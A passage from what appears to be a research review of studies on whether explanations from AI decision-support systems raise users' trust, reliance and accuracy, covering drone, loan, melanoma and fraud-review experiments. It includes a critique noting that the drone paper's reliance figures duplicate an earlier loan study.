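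Average trust was 4.23 with the conversational interface and 4.20 with the dashboard. Participants rated the conversational explanations slightly more useful (4.10 against 3.90) and reported slightly better understanding (3.78 against 3.68). With 19 people per group, a difference had to be about 0.9 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of reaching significance, so the similar trust averages are weak evidence that participants trusted the two interfaces equally.

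The reported behaviour differed far more. Agreement with the system rose from 0.74 without explanations to 0.86 with the dashboard and 0.89 with the conversational interface. Relative self-reliance (RSR) fell from 0.57 to 0.29 and 0.11. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made the advice easier to accept, so people checked it less.

These reliance figures cannot count as independent evidence because they match those of an earlier experiment on loan applications, *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), which the drone paper doesn't cite. All five test statistics, all 15 standard deviations and 13 of the 15 averages for the corresponding groups are identical. The test statistics come from five groups totalling 306 people in the loan study and three groups totalling 57 people in the drone study. Separate experiments could not plausibly agree to two decimal places on so many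 figures.

Only the two averages for accuracy with explanations differ, at 0.74 and 0.71 in the drone paper and 0.65 and 0.63 in the loan study. The standard deviations and test statistic for those averages are still the same in both papers. Whatever caused the overlap, the drone paper's claims about reliance and accuracy, including the apparent difference in RSR between the two interfaces, need a correction or an explanation before anyone uses them. The trust ratings come from questionnaires and may be sound, but they deserve less weight until the overlap is explained.

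The loan experiment is therefore the better source for this pattern, although its participants were crowdworkers. Each judged ten applications, first alone and then with AI advice that was right on seven. People who saw any of the four explanation interfaces agreed with the AI more often than people who saw only the advice. They were also worse at keeping a right answer when the advice was wrong, which is what RSR measures. RSR was lowest with the language-model interface. Each person's RSR depended on at most three decisions, but the groups had about 61 people each and the difference was large.

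Neither accuracy nor confidence differed significantly between the groups. The researchers recorded confidence before and after the advice, and it generally rose with or without explanations. The study therefore did not reproduce the fraud-review finding that explanations raise confidence beyond the effect of the advice alone. However, its comparison between groups could have missed a difference of less than about half a standard deviation. The fraud study had more statistical power because it compared each reviewer with themselves.

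The experiment also used three parts of Körber's trust questionnaire. Explanations significantly raised scores for understanding and predictability, but not for reliability and competence or for general trust. People who rated the AI as more reliable and competent followed it more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. So even if a more faithful explanation raised cognitive trust, decisions would not necessarily improve.

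A more encouraging result in the loan study came from asking participants which three features mattered most and comparing their answers with SHAP's ranking. Participants whose answers matched SHAP's ranking more closely made better decisions, but they were also more inclined to follow wrong advice. This is a correlation across participants, so it might only mean that attentive participants did well at both tasks.

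Neither study tests whether fidelity or stability predicts trust, because the interfaces within each study used the same explanation methods. Nguyen and colleagues computed a deletion-type fidelity score, but only to check the SHAP values. Such a score doesn't cover what a language model then writes about those values, and a conversational explanation can misdescribe a faithful chart.

### Doctors diagnosing melanoma

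Studies in medicine have larger samples of professionals. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and then with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named features that dermatologists use, such as black dots at the edge of the lesion, and outlined where the AI had found them.

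| | Alone | With AI | With AI and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The AI's diagnosis significantly raised balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on melanomas and the accuracy on moles. Adding the explanation did not raise balanced accuracy further, but it significantly increased agreement with the AI, by 2.4 points. When the AI was wrong, the increase in agreement was twice as large but far less certain, with an interval from −1.2 to 10.9 points.

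Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised confidence by 12.25% and trust by 17.52%. The average ratings rose much less, from about 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence and from about 6.7 to 7.0 for trust, or roughly 3.5% each. The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change on each image. If one rating goes from 4 to 8 and another from 8 to 4, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25% even though the mean rating is unchanged.

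Everyone also saw the explanations last, on lesions they had already judged with the AI's help, so some of the rise may come from practice. The system also displayed its certainty for the first time in that phase, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the certainty display from the effect of the explanations.

Clinicians' trust depended far more on whether they agreed with the diagnosis than on the explanation. It averaged 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they didn't. A per-case trust rating like this largely measures agreement, so it is poorly suited to detecting differences between explanations. The researchers therefore looked only at cases of agreement when they tested what drives trust. In those cases, trust rose slightly with the overlap between the features the clinician had chosen in the first phase and those in the AI's explanation (correlation 0.087). In the phase without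 explanations, the correlation was −0.05 and not significant, as one would expect if clinicians were responding to the explanations.

This is the closest any of these medical results comes to correlating a property of single explanations with professionals' trust, but the property is plausibility rather than fidelity. The named features are connected to the output, because the system diagnoses melanoma when it detects at least two melanoma features, but this rule doesn't explain how the network detected each feature. The researchers also computed a deletion-type fidelity score for heat maps and used it to compare their AI with an ordinary classifier. Matching those scores with the ratings image by image would test whether fidelity predicts clinicians' confidence.

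A later experiment had a different result for accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images while a device tracked their eyes. Seeing explanations raised their balanced accuracy by a significant 2.8 percentage points compared with seeing the AI's diagnosis alone. On 16 images that is less than half an image per dermatologist, but it means that explanations do not always raise confidence without raising accuracy. The earlier study's estimate of 0.9 points is also compatible with a small benefit, and neither result supports a large one.

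### Trust ratings from other professionals

*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, includes seven studies of medical imaging. Four found that explanations were associated with higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. Much of this evidence is opinion. In one of the four, 70% of pathologists agreed that the explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed. Asking people whether an explanation increased their trust encourages them to say yes and doesn't show that they would have trusted the system less without it. Another study in the review used radiologists' confidence as a proxy for trust, although one can rise while the other falls.

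*Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload* (Apak, 2026) compared two interfaces that three experienced press-line operators used to diagnose faults in a hydraulic press. One gave only warnings and error codes, and the other added causes, confidence cues and recommended actions. The operators filled in Jian's trust scale, and Apak reports steadier trust with the second interface. But the paper gives no scores, and the effect of the explanations can't be separated from that of the recommended actions. A study of three people can do little more than suggest questions for a larger one.

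The wording of the trust question can affect the result even when the explanations stay the same. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) gave 108 people AI advice on planning meals for diabetes, with 18 people for each kind of support. Among those who got text explanations, ratings of the system's reliability rose from 4.7 to 5.6, while ratings of trust fell from 5.2 to 4.9, a change that was not significant. Visual explanations gave the same pattern. Asking only about "trust" would have missed the improvement in perceived reliability, which is part of cognitive trust. The participants were not professionals, so the pattern needs checking with operators.

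None of these studies correlates a validated cognitive-trust scale with fidelity or stability scores among professionals. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had computed scores and fraud analysts' confidence ratings for every case, but did not use a trust questionnaire. Chanda and colleagues asked over a hundred clinicians to rate their trust in each case, but related those ratings to plausibility rather than to fidelity or stability. The loan experiment used validated trust subscales, but it recruited crowdworkers and did not vary the fidelity of the explanations. A fraud department that already logs its charts could fill much of this gap with little extra work. It could randomly assign explainers to analysts for a few weeks, compute the scores from the logs, and ask each analyst to complete Madsen and Gregor's items on reliability, competence and understandability at the end. The study would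 need many analysts, though, because each would contribute only one trust rating.
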